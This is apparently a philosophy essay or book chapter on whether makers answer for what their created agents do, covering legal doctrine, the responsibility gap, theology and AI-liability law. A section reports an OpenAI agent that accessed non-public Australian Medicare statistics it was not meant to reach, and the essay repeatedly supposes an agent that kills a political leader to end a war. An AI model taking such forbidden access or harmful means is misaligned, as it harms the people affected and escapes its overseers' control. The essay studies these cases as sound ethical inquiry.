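Lawyers have a broader maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, or "whoever acts through another acts personally". It means that a company must honour the contracts its agents sign and pay when one of its drivers injures someone on his rounds, even if the driver is a competent adult who was entirely to blame. If the maxim applied to makers without restriction, they would answer for innocent and guilty agents alike.

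But courts mostly use the maxim to decide who pays damages. In *R v Huggins* (1730), a prisoner in London's Fleet Prison died after the deputy warden's servant shut him in a damp room. The judges held that the warden was not guilty of murder, because the jury had not found that he ordered the treatment or consented to it. They added that people answer for their deputies in civil cases but not in criminal ones. The maxim therefore gives good support to the claim that a maker owes repair to the leader's family, but much weaker support to the claim that the maker is a killer.

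### Makers who determine the goals

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues for treating even an autonomous machine as an instrument. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she thinks a robot can be a servant without being a person. People determine a robot's goals, either directly or by specifying its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence. However indirectly they do this, the process starts with someone's deliberate decision to create a robot. She adds that if a robot's only goals come from its user, one can argue that it is just an extension of the user.

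Responsibility for a robot should then work as it does for any other tool. Damage is ordinarily the operator's fault, and if bad manufacturing caused it, the operator can sue the manufacturer. Bryson sees no technological reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous mobile gun when nobody expects it from a cash machine or a dishwasher. She compares blaming a robot with blaming American privates, as "bad apples", for the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. She allows that the privates may well have been culpable, but holds that ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that had created their environment.

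She also describes a less dramatic way for people to pass off responsibility. An unstaffed railway station usually works well, and its machines may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk could. But if a train skips its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find you a taxi to the airport. Nobody decided to strand you, but the company now takes responsibility only for what the machines can do, where it used to take responsibility for what a reasonable employee would do.

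Deciding to create a robot makes people a cause of what it does, but only in the sense that parents are a cause of their children's crimes. Bryson's better argument is that people choose a robot's motivations and design how it makes decisions. A maker who chose the motivations could have chosen others. The argument's strength depends on whether makers can reliably instil the motivations they choose. If a machine picks up an aim during training that nobody wanted, its makers have determined that aim only in Bryson's most indirect sense.

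She also argues about what people ought to build. She says she is asking which description of robots is appropriate as well as which is accurate, and she thinks builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners owe nothing. A rule that people always answer for their machines would be a good one for a society that followed this advice. It might still be good if somebody built a machine that was more than a tool, but it would then be a policy for allocating responsibility rather than a description of who had done what.

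In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) considered the harder case of an agent that changes its own programming. They were replying to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued that computers are moral agents or may soon be. They model the agent's behaviour as depending on a table. If the agent cannot modify the table, anyone who takes the designer's view of it can tell that it is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. Even if the agent can rewrite the whole table, and can learn and form intentions well enough to meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, Grodzinsky and colleagues say the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility". The change from "full" to "strong" leaves room for the agent to bear some responsibility too.

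### When the agent surprises its maker

Makers can answer for the means as for their own acts without always being equally to blame, because people are not to blame for everything they do themselves. This matters most for open means, which are the hardest test for the view because it seems harsh to blame a maker who spent years testing an agent, and had every reason to expect it to negotiate, as much as an assassin. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has killed the child, but has not murdered anyone and may have done nothing wrong. A driver who was reading a message at the time has done something much worse.

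If the agent's killing counts as the maker's own act, the usual excuses should apply. A maker who tested the agent for years is like the careful driver, and one who never wondered how it would end the war is like the driver with the phone. On this reading, the open case does not refute the view, but the view no longer implies that the maker deserves full blame for every means the agent uses.

The comparison may also understate the maker's responsibility. The child's death did nothing to get the driver home, while the agent killed the leader because his death would achieve what the maker wanted. A maker who has an agent search for ways to end a war, and gives it no reason to reject murder, can hardly call the murder it finds a pure accident. The maker also benefited, since the killing produced the peace treaty. It is therefore reasonable to expect more care from a maker who leaves the means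 open than from an ordinary driver, especially if the agent is good at finding methods that people overlook.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that even a very demanding standard of care would leave certain harms for which nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The argument runs roughly as follows:

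1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen what it would do.
2. Some machines learn or choose in ways that their makers and users can neither control nor foresee.
3. So it is not fair to blame the makers or users for some of the harms these machines do.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machines.
5. So for some harms there is nobody whom we can fairly blame.

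Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up learning machines and would have to face the gap. Sparrow concluded instead that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because he believed that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argued that nobody could answer for it. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrongly, and blaming them for its independent choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer did not pick the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the aircraft.

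The second premise is unclear, because a maker can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park cannot predict whom it will attack, but knows that it may attack somebody. Likewise, a maker who cannot predict an agent's next move may still know that agents of this sort sometimes do terrible things. If fair blame requires foresight of the particular act, the first premise is too strict, because it would excuse the person who released the tiger. If foresight of the kind of harm is enough, the second premise is false of many machines, and the gap is much smaller than Matthias supposed.

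This suggests blaming makers for deciding to make and release the agent. Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, calls one version of this the Fault View. On this view, a person who activated a weapon knowing that it might cause harms it should not cause may have been reckless, and a person who did not know may have been negligent. Eggert objects that the view may lead us to underestimate how far a system's agency is its own. She points out that an algorithm can follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable and uncontrollable, and that one system may do some things autonomously and others under human control.

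Her objection does not excuse makers who could have guessed what might happen, since the tiger's owner does not control it either. But it does show that the Fault View misses some cases. Not knowing about a risk is negligent only if one ought to have known, and a maker who took every reasonable precaution may have no fault of either kind. Even when there is a fault, it may be much smaller than the harm. We can blame a careless maker for carelessness, but we would not usually call the maker a murderer.

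A legislature can also impose strict liability on makers, which would help the leader's family without settling whether anybody was to blame. Eggert argues more generally that people can owe compensation without being morally responsible, for instance because they caused the harm or benefited from an injustice. In her view, a responsibility gap need not trouble us if we do not want to punish anyone. She notes that victims whose attackers have died may still have claims to compensation.

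Eggert thinks accountability still matters when there is compensation. Other things being equal, she says, the world is in better moral order when duties of repair rest on somebody's responsible agency. But suppose autonomous cars would cause far fewer deaths than human drivers, though nobody would be responsible for the deaths that remained. Eggert thinks it would be fetishistic to prefer the larger number of deaths because somebody was responsible for them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extend Sparrow's conclusion to a general ban on agents for which nobody could answer.

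The remaining reply is that somebody could volunteer to take responsibility. Eggert discusses a proposal of this kind by Maximilian Kiener, in which people would accept responsibility for harms their AI systems might cause, somewhat as they might sign a waiver. They could do so because they expect to benefit. Eggert asks whether accepting responsibility could be a duty, and whether anyone could enforce it. She also doubts that benefit is the right basis, because the usual principle that beneficiaries should pay applies to people who have gained unjustly, whereas the expected benefit here may be a reduction in harm that justifies using the system.

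Volunteering also cannot make a person guilty. People can take on debts by agreeing to them, and they can agree to explain themselves, apologise and put things right. But a man who offers to take the blame for a murder he had nothing to do with is not guilty of it, even if he goes to prison.

### An agent without duties

Eggert also raises a problem about the victim. We normally suppose that someone violates your right not to be killed by breaching a duty not to kill you. Existing AI systems cannot assess whether a harm is right or wrong, and she takes them to have no duties in any conventional sense. She calls this *Agency Without Duties*. If such a machine kills the party leader, and nobody can trace the death to a human breach of duty, it is hard to say how anyone violated his rights. In most cases a designer or user will have breached a duty, so the puzzle will not arise. Eggert examines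 three ways of dealing with the cases where none of them did.

Eggert finds it inadequate to say that the leader was merely unlucky, as if lightning had struck him or a shark had attacked him. Being hit by an autonomous car is different from being hit by a reckless driver, but she thinks it is also different from being hit by a trolley that the wind set moving. She also says that harming people who have a right not to be harmed should have serious consequences, such as obligations to put things right. A defender of the bad-luck answer could reply that society may compensate unlucky people too, which fits Eggert's view that compensation does not require moral responsibility. But if the leader was merely unlucky, his widow could not complain that anyone had wronged him, though she could still ask for help.

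Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* suggests another answer, because on her account something can violate a right without being a moral agent. The widow could then say that the machine violated her husband's rights, and she would have a stronger claim to compensation than a victim of bad luck has. Critics have often attacked this feature. Jeff McMahan, for example, says that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot be subject to a moral constraint and so cannot violate a right. Eggert suspects that the difficulty will remain. To apply Thomson's idea to machines, we would probably need a new category of moral agent that could violate duties but not meaningfully discharge them.

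The last possibility is to build machines that act as though they had duties. Eggert calls this the Moral Room, after John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. A weapon could similarly follow a moral rulebook and behave as though it knew that civilians have a right not to be harmed. Eggert objects that complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires, while knowing what else one could have done. The machine lacks what she calls *moral receptiveness*. Someone with it can notice the moral features of a situation, can reason about them even when the situation is new, and cares about getting the answer right.

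Moral receptiveness matters more in some jobs than in others. Eggert sees no reason to want it in a machine that sorts recycling, but thinks it may be decisive when a court passes sentence. The leader would be much better off with a machine that reliably behaved as though it were bound than with one that did not, whether or not it cared. The rulebook makes deaths like his less likely, but if the machine still failed and killed him, the rules would not help us say who had wronged him.

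Eggert makes a further claim that may be the view's best defence in these cases. She holds that we have a duty to ensure that the agents we create are responsible, just as we have a duty to create just institutions. She compares this duty to the reasons for not appointing psychopaths as judges, and to parents' duty to raise children capable of compassion. If she is right, someone who hands a decision about killing to an agent that cannot want to do the right thing may have done wrong before the agent does anything. The widow would then have a complaint against the maker even though nobody foresaw the killing.

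But this defence applies only to agents that lack moral receptiveness. A maker who fulfilled Eggert's duty would have created an agent that could itself be blamed, so the maker would have a better case for bearing less of the blame.

Treating the machine's act as the maker's own also raises a problem about which acts are permissible. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Eggert suggests that part of what makes the push wrong may be what it shows about the person pushing. If so, that part is missing when a robot does it, and she worries that a forbidden act might become permissible just because people had handed it to a machine. This worry challenges the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which holds that we should program machines to do whatever a person ought to do in the same circumstances and is examined in a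 later section. Eggert suggests focusing on the victims' rights, for example by giving weapons the rule "never kill civilians".

### The defence that the machine did it

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Its definition of artificial intelligence covers systems that act on explicit or implicit objectives, so the section can apply even if the maker never stated the system's goal. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025 and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

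The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators, acknowledged that there were no examples of defendants using this argument successfully. Its one example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. The case was easy because the chatbot was speaking to customers on the airline's own website, and the tribunal saw no difference between information from the chatbot and information on a static page.

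According to the briefing, the law preserves the principle that people are responsible for the harms they cause, however autonomous their tools are. This assumes that they caused the harm in the legally relevant sense, which a maker surprised by what its system did might well dispute. The final text expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system.

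In California, then, a maker cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted independently, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The law does not address the first premise of the responsibility-gap argument, and because it concerns civil claims, it does not decide whether anyone is guilty of a crime.

### OpenAI's answer in Sydney

At a hearing in Australia, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, answered publicly for means that its AI agent had used and that, by the company's own account, it had not intended. On 18 June 2026 the agent accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that the agent had been researching public medical spending, and that OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to patient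 records. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and informed the government on 10 September.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He began with an apology and said, "We should have handled our responsibilities better," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports him as saying that the breach "should not have happened" and that OpenAI should have contacted ministers immediately. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as calling the incident accidental. He also told the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites.

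Kwon did not offer the agent's independence as an excuse in any of these reports. But he apologised mostly for the delay in telling the government. People at OpenAI were responsible for that delay in the ordinary way, so blaming the company for weeks of silence requires no theory about created agents. He accepted less responsibility for the access itself. He said that it should not have happened and described new precautions, which amounts to admitting that OpenAI should have prevented it. That is much closer to the Fault View than to saying that OpenAI had itself gone into the files.

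The government has so far taken a similar approach. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the incident. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can penalise AI companies, which will have to report such incidents. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It adds that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for this incident, although the planned legislation may cover similar incidents in future.

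One recommendation was to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit the offence if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun suggests that the machine is the company's instrument, but the offence would punish the company for its own failure to take care rather than treat the machine's conduct as the company's own. A company that had taken reasonable steps would be innocent even if its agent had caused serious harm.

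## The view that the made agent's own choice limits the maker's responsibility

A poisoner who has an unsuspecting waiter serve a poisoned glass has killed whoever drinks it. But if the waiter knows about the poison, could safely refuse, and serves the glass anyway, he is a murderer, and the poisoner looks more like his accomplice. Some people think about makers in the same way. If the made agent is a moral agent and decides for itself to kill the party leader, they regard the killing as the agent's act and hold the maker responsible only for contributing to it.

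### Choices that break the causal chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known statement of the legal principle behind this view in *Causation in the Law*. A person who creates a situation that a second person exploits is normally not criminally responsible for the result if the second person's act is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two are not acting in concert.

*Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal-law blog, describes *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, in which Britain's House of Lords relied on this principle. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed the syringe to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because Bosque was an adult who knew what he was doing and chose to do it. They quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who said that urging someone to act, however effectively, does not cause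 the act in the way a stove causes a kettle to boil.

It is not always obvious what a person must know to make an informed choice. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, died in 2015 after drinking whisky that Benjamin Field had made available to him. He also had a sedative in his body. A jury convicted Field of murder, and the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict in 2021. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R*, the judges compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him. Farquhar believed he was drinking with someone who cared for him, so in their view his decision to drink was not informed.

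A different panel of the Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning in April 2026. According to its judgment, *Benjamin Field and The King* (2026), a secret intention that Farquhar should die did not change the act of drinking or make his decision any less free, deliberate and informed. The Supreme Court later agreed that the conviction was unsafe, and Field faces a retrial. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* quotes Lord Leggatt's explanation that the effects of alcohol "do not depend on the intention of the person who pours you a drink".

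Farquhar was the victim, so the case is only an analogy for an agent that kills somebody else. But it suggests that a made agent can make an informed choice without knowing why its maker created it. Suppose the maker secretly wants the leader's seat, and truthfully tells the agent only that the leader's death would end the war. The agent then understands what it is doing when it kills him. If the maker instead falsely tells it that the leader is about to detonate a bomb, the agent is much more like the unsuspecting waiter.

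Hart and Honoré's condition about acting in concert limits when makers can use the principle as a defence. If a maker specifies the killing of the leader and the agent accepts that task, the two are acting in concert, so the maker cannot use the defence.

Hart and Honoré claimed to be describing common sense, and Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that recent experimental psychology supports what they said about the importance of choice. This is evidence that people treat choices as special when they look for causes, but not that they are right to do so. One of the best-known explanations of the legal doctrine also comes from a scholar who had doubts about it.

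### The maker as an accomplice

The law of complicity makes one person liable for a crime that another commits, usually because the first intentionally helped or encouraged it. As Williams pointed out, if persuading somebody to commit a crime counted as causing it, the persuader would be another perpetrator and lawyers would not need the category of accomplice. In *Reckless Complicity*, Sanford Kadish (1997) writes that if you have not willingly joined a responsible person's action, "what he causes is his doing, not yours".

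Someone who willingly joins in a crime can be just as culpable as the person who carries it out, so a maker who creates an agent to murder the leader gains very little by being called an accomplice. The distinction matters more for makers who took a risk. In one of Kadish's examples, a bedridden employee gives a known burglar the combination of his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch some papers. The employee realises that the burglar may come back for the money, which he does. The employee was reckless but did not intend to take part in a burglary.

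Kadish uses two more examples to show how much weight people give to another person's choice. A driver with bald tyres and bad brakes crosses a mountain road in winter, skids and kills a hitchhiker. The accident would not have happened without a sudden storm, a drop in temperature and a hitchhiker standing in that spot, yet nobody blames the driver less for that. A father lends his car to his daredevil son, knowing that the son has not learned to drive, and the son kills someone. Kadish thinks most people feel that the father deserves less punishment than the son. He argues that they feel this way because they regard human actions as unlike other events, and that probabilities can't explain the difference, since the driver's accident also depended on further events.

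Kadish did not find this rationally convincing and suspected that the feeling was a product of evolution. He also described a more practical reason for the law's attitude, which is that people should be able to go about their lawful business without worrying about the crimes others might commit. A car-hire firm would find it hard to operate if it were guilty of every robbery in which a customer used one of its cars.

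This practical reason is much weaker for makers. The firm has to deal with the customers who turn up, and the father did not choose his son's temperament. A maker who selects an agent's character has far more control over whether the agent will commit a crime, and is better able to prevent it.

Kadish also discusses a case that resembles the instruction to end the war "by any means". A Californian named Luparello told his men to get information from a man "at any cost". They failed to get it, and one of them later waited outside the man's home and shot him dead. The court upheld Luparello's conviction for first-degree murder because the killing was a foreseeable result of the assault he had encouraged. Kadish objected that this punished Luparello for premeditated murder when he had at most been negligent about whether a murder would happen.

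The law has since moved towards Kadish's position. California largely abolished this route to a murder conviction in 2018. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing an accomplice's crime is evidence of intending to help with it, but not a substitute for that intention. The court accepted that the intention can be conditional, so makers who deliberately left their agent the option of killing would still be accomplices. Makers who never thought of killing would be guilty of a lesser offence.

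### The free-will defence

Theologians have long used a similar idea to argue that God is not responsible for the murders people commit. As Mawson outlines it in *The problem of evil and moral indifference*, the free-will defence holds that evil necessarily accompanies free will and that free will makes the world better despite the evil.

Alvin Plantinga developed the most influential modern version in *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974). He was not trying to discover God's actual reasons for allowing evil. He wanted only to show, against Mackie, that an omnipotent and wholly good God could exist in a world that contains evil. His argument runs roughly as follows:

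1. A creature does something freely only if nothing, including God, determines that it will do it.
2. A world whose creatures freely do more good than evil is better, other things being equal, than a world with no free creatures.
3. God can create free creatures but cannot make them freely do only what is right, because then they would not be doing it freely.
4. So a good God might create free creatures even though some of them would do wrong.

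An obvious reply is that God could have created only those creatures who would always freely choose well, since a person who never does wrong is logically possible. Plantinga answers with the example of Curley Smith, a corrupt mayor of Boston who accepts a bribe of $35,000. Suppose he would also have accepted $20,000 in the same circumstances. Then God could have arranged for him to be offered $20,000 in those circumstances, but not for him to freely turn it down, because that choice depended on Curley.

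Plantinga then suggests that perhaps every creature God could have made would have done at least one wrong thing if left free. He calls this condition transworld depravity. If it is possible that all possible creatures suffer from it, then God may have been unable to create a world with moral good and no moral evil.

This is a good reply to the charge of contradiction, but it does little to excuse the maker of an agent that kills. Plantinga's God accepts some wrongdoing for the sake of creatures who freely do good. The maker wanted a treaty, and the agent's freedom was at best useful for getting one. Even if every possible agent would do something wrong at some point, it would be surprising if all of them would have shot the party leader.

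### Whether God is the author of sin

The free-will defence depends on creatures having choices that God does not determine. In a passage that Mawson quotes, David Hume considers what follows if they have none, comparing the Creator to a man who lights the fuse of a mine. The man is responsible for the explosion whether the fuse is long or short. By the same reasoning, if every human action follows inevitably from the creation of the world, then either no action is wicked or the Creator shares the guilt.

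Mawson offers believers a fallback argument in case Hume is right about determinism. He argues that, unless certain forms of consequentialism are true, God's choice of which universe to create would be a choice between morally indifferent options, like choosing the colour of a car. Part of his case is that you can reasonably blame someone on your own behalf only if their act left you worse off than you would have been had they done something else. It is hard to say how any of us would have been better off if God had created a universe in which we did not exist. But the party leader was already alive when the maker created the agent, and he would have been much better off without it.

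Medieval theologians had an additional difficulty. They believed that God sustains every creature and every act at each moment, so they could not say that God had made the world and then left it alone. Thomas Aquinas answered that God causes the act of sin but not what is sinful about it. He compared sin to a limp, in which the power of movement causes the movement but a crooked leg causes the limping. On this account, the sinfulness of a murder is a defect in the murderer's will, which fails to follow reason, and God does not cause that defect by sustaining the murderer's arm.

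The comparison works well for people who supply only the power. An electricity company that keeps a murderer's lights on has no share in the murder. The comparison works less well for a creator, who is responsible for the leg as well as the power to walk. Aquinas would say that God gave the murderer a sound will, which then went wrong by itself, but this answer again relies on the creature's freedom. A human maker who built an agent with no concern for human life could not give that answer, because the agent had the defect from the start.

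### When the maker knows what each agent would do

In the sixteenth century the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina proposed a theory of how God could control history while leaving people free. On this theory, God knows everything that could happen. God also knows what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation, and Molina called this middle knowledge. Once God decides which creatures to make and where to put them, God knows everything that will happen. God decides whether a situation arises, but not what a creature would freely do in it.

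For our purposes, this makes the problem worse. A maker might have a list of a million possible agents and know what each would freely do about the war. Most would negotiate, but the maker wants the leader dead, so they choose an agent that would shoot him and create it without ever mentioning a killing. A dinner host could do something similar by finding out which guest would stab a rival after three glasses of wine and seating the two together. The host would plainly have plotted a murder, even though the guest chose freely.

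Molinists reply that God does not make it true that a creature would sin. The creature could have chosen well, and if it had been going to, God would have known that instead. They add that God permits the sin without intending it, and creates the sinner for the sake of some good. On their view, God also could not create many worlds that sound possible, because free creatures would not choose as those worlds require. Perhaps any other creation with as much good would have contained just as much evil.

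The point about what the creature could have done explains how the guest can be guilty, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't make the host innocent. The rest of the reply is more useful because it is about why the maker chose this agent. A maker who would have been equally happy with an agent that negotiated did not choose this one for the killing. If the maker would have rejected an agent that negotiated and gone back to the list for another, the killing was the reason for the choice.

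Even God's case is difficult by this standard. In the Book of Genesis, Joseph's brothers sell him into slavery, he rises to power in Egypt, and he saves many people from famine. Joseph tells his brothers that they meant him harm but God meant it for good. If God arranged matters so that the brothers would freely commit this crime, the crime was a means to the good and not an unwanted side effect. Molinists may say that God only made use of a sin the brothers were responsible for, but the dinner host could say much the same.

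Some philosophers reject middle knowledge. Robert Adams argued in 1977 that nothing seems to make it true that a merely possible person would freely do one thing rather than another, in which case there is nothing for God to know. This would undermine Molina's theory, but it would do little to reduce human makers' responsibility. A maker who has tested similar agents and seen 99 out of 100 choose to kill does not need middle knowledge to select one for that purpose.

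### Whether there is a fixed amount of responsibility

People who say that the agent's choice limits the maker's responsibility may be thinking of responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among the guilty parties. The Conversation's *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, by David Danks and Mike Kirby, comes close to this view. Danks and Kirby explain that theologians of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries traced decisions to the intellect, which identifies the reasonable options, and the will, which selects among them. On a rainy day, you use your intellect to decide to take an umbrella and your will to choose the red one. If the intellect leaves only one option, the person is not responsible, and one might even conclude that God is, although the theologians were wary of saying so.

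Danks and Kirby apply this to a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian. The developers are responsible if they specified exactly how the taxi should behave at crosswalks, but the taxi is responsible if the crosswalk had unusual markings and it selected an option they did not expect. However, developers who never tested the taxi on unusual crosswalks could be to blame for that omission, whatever the taxi selected. Danks and Kirby also concede that such taxis almost certainly lack abilities that moral agents need, such as the ability to shape their own values. If so, the taxi cannot take over anyone's share of the responsibility.

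Alex Kaiserman (2021) calls the idea of a fixed amount of responsibility the "pie fallacy". He argues that how responsible you are for an outcome depends on facts about you, the outcome and the connection between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. If a man pays an assassin to kill the leader, and the police later discover that another client had paid the assassin for the same killing, the first man's guilt does not fall by half.

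Both the maker and the made agent can be fully to blame for the killing, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. Compensation often is, which may be why people make the mistake of treating blame the same way. If the leader's widow is owed a fixed sum, whatever the made agent pays reduces what the maker owes.

The agent's capacity for choice can still affect the maker's blame in another way. An agent that understands what murder is and can refuse to commit it is usually safer than one that cannot. Makers who worked to create such an agent, and had good reason to trust it, took a precaution. They deserve less blame than makers who took none, even if the agent never harms anyone. But a maker who gave an agent a conscience, knowing that the agent would ignore it, took little precaution.

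### Blaming what one has made

The maker who specified the killing might later tell the agent that it ought to have refused. The agent could agree and still question the maker's right to say so, which philosophers call the standing to blame. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen described how people can lose this standing, either by having done something similar themselves or by being involved in the wrong they condemn. The maker loses it in the second way. The leader's widow had no part in the killing, so she can condemn both the agent and the maker.

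So an agent can be guilty even if its maker is in no position to blame it. But Patrick Todd argued in 2012 that when the maker has determined everything the agent does, the best explanation of why the maker could not fairly blame the agent is that the agent is not responsible at all. Whether he is right depends on the zygote argument about designed agents, which a later section examines.

Makers who did not expect the agent to kill are in a better position to reproach it. A careful maker who is appalled at what the agent did can reproach it, as a parent can reproach a grown child for a murder, but a careless maker probably ought to apologise first.

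A maker might also claim authority over the agent just because they created it. Some believers think that people owe God worship, obedience and gratitude because God created them, and one traditional account, perhaps John Locke's, compares God's authority to the rights of an owner. Philosophers of religion can test such claims by imagining that humans create artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as our own. If the machine would not owe us worship, that is some evidence that any duty to worship God comes from something other than God's having created us.

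The comparison also applies to what creators owe their creations. If people would have to promote the well-being of machines they made, God presumably has a similar obligation to us, which makes the problem of evil harder to answer. Some philosophers think a perfect being has no such obligation, which might suggest human creators have none either. The analogy is imperfect, since human makers are neither perfectly good nor all-powerful, and a believer could say that God's authority comes from those qualities.

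If creation alone does not give a maker the right to obedience, the made agent has no duty to kill the leader just because its maker wants it to, so it cannot excuse the killing by saying that it owed its maker everything. If makers have some obligation to the well-being of what they create, creating an agent to become a murderer seems to fall short of it.

### The six cases

In the three cases where the made agent is a mere mechanism, it makes no choice of the kind that could limit its maker's responsibility. Proponents of this view can therefore accept what the previous view implies about traps, devices and careless testing. They disagree with it only when the made agent is a moral agent.

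If the maker specified the killing, the disagreement is mostly about what to call the maker. The agent has committed murder and the maker is an accomplice, and accomplices can be as guilty as murderers. The agent's freedom does matter if it refuses, because the leader then survives and the maker has only tried to have him killed.

The view's implications are less clear when the maker foresaw the killing but did not ask for it. Courts disagree about comparable human cases. As Kadish reports, the California Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Beeman, who had told two burglars about the layout and contents of his sister-in-law's home. The trial judge had told the jury that it was enough for Beeman to know the burglars' plan, but the higher court required that he meant to help them. Other courts hold that knowledge is enough. An early draft of the Model Penal Code would have made knowing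 help enough if it substantially facilitated the crime, a test that would exclude someone who merely washed a drunk driver's glass.

Under the Californian standard, a maker who knew that the agent would kill, but would have preferred it to negotiate, is not an accomplice. That seems too lenient. The main argument for the standard is that shopkeepers and landlords should not have to police their customers. Makers are in a different position because they chose to create an agent that they knew would kill, and it is hard to think of more substantial help. A maker who selected the agent because it would kill is as guilty as one who gave the order.

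The view is most plausible when a maker created a moral agent to end the war and did not expect it to decide to kill. If the maker gave the agent a conscience and tested it for years, the killing is the agent's crime, and the maker is like the parent of a grown child who commits murder. A maker who never considered how the agent would deal with the veto is more like the father who lent his car to his son. The father deserves blame for lending it, though most people would blame the son more.

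## The view that one may make an agent to do what one may not do oneself

Eggert worried that people might make a forbidden act permissible just by handing it to a machine. Francis and Karhu argue that people can do this in some cases, and that it is sometimes the right thing to do. Their claim is about what a maker may do, and it does not depend on the machine taking on any of the blame, which they think no existing machine could do.

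### The Reduction to Acts Thesis

Francis and Karhu oppose the *Reduction to Acts Thesis*, which many people would find natural. According to this thesis, one may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human being may do it in the same situation. Situations count as the same if the available options have the same morally relevant effects. If the thesis is true, nobody needs a separate ethics of programming. To decide whether a self-driving car should swerve, we only have to decide whether an impartial person at the controls should make it swerve.

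One short argument for the thesis is that we ought to program machines to do what they ought to do, and that what they ought to do depends on the effects of the options, which are the same whether a person or a machine is choosing. Francis and Karhu reply that existing machines have no duties, so there is nothing they morally ought to do. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a toaster ought to toast bread, but only in the sense that a toaster that doesn't is defective. In that sense, an autonomous weapon ought to fire whenever an authorised soldier sends it a valid order, even an order to fire on an innocent civilian, which an impartial person plainly ought not to give.

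This argument for the thesis fails, but the thesis could still be true, so Francis and Karhu look for counterexamples. They consider only machines that behave as their programmers intended. If someone programs a weapon for use where there are no civilians, and an army sends it into a town, Francis and Karhu presume that the army is at fault. Their conclusions therefore cover only specified means, not open ones.

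### Machines whose behaviour people can predict

Someone who programs a car to brake for pedestrians gives it a disposition, a settled tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. The car may go on to brake for dozens of pedestrians, or it may never meet one. Francis and Karhu think that the ethics of programming is therefore closer to the ethics of acquiring dispositions than to the ethics of acting.

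Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that it can be rational to become disposed to act irrationally. Suppose your car breaks down in a desert, and a stranger will drive you home only for money that you cannot pay until you get there. You are also transparent, meaning that other people can see what you are disposed to do. If you always do whatever is best for yourself, you will not pay once you are home. The stranger sees this and drives off. You would have done better to be someone who keeps promises even when breaking them would be better for you, although paying once you were home would have been irrational by the standard of self-interest.

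Francis and Karhu apply this to a future police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots. The department could program the robots to use lethal force immediately in every kidnapping, which would predictably kill the hostages as well as the kidnappers. If the department announced this publicly, would-be kidnappers would expect to die, and there would probably be no kidnappings. Francis and Karhu think that this programming may well be permissible. But it seems wrong for a human operator to order a robot to do the same thing during an actual kidnapping, when it is too late to deter the kidnapper.

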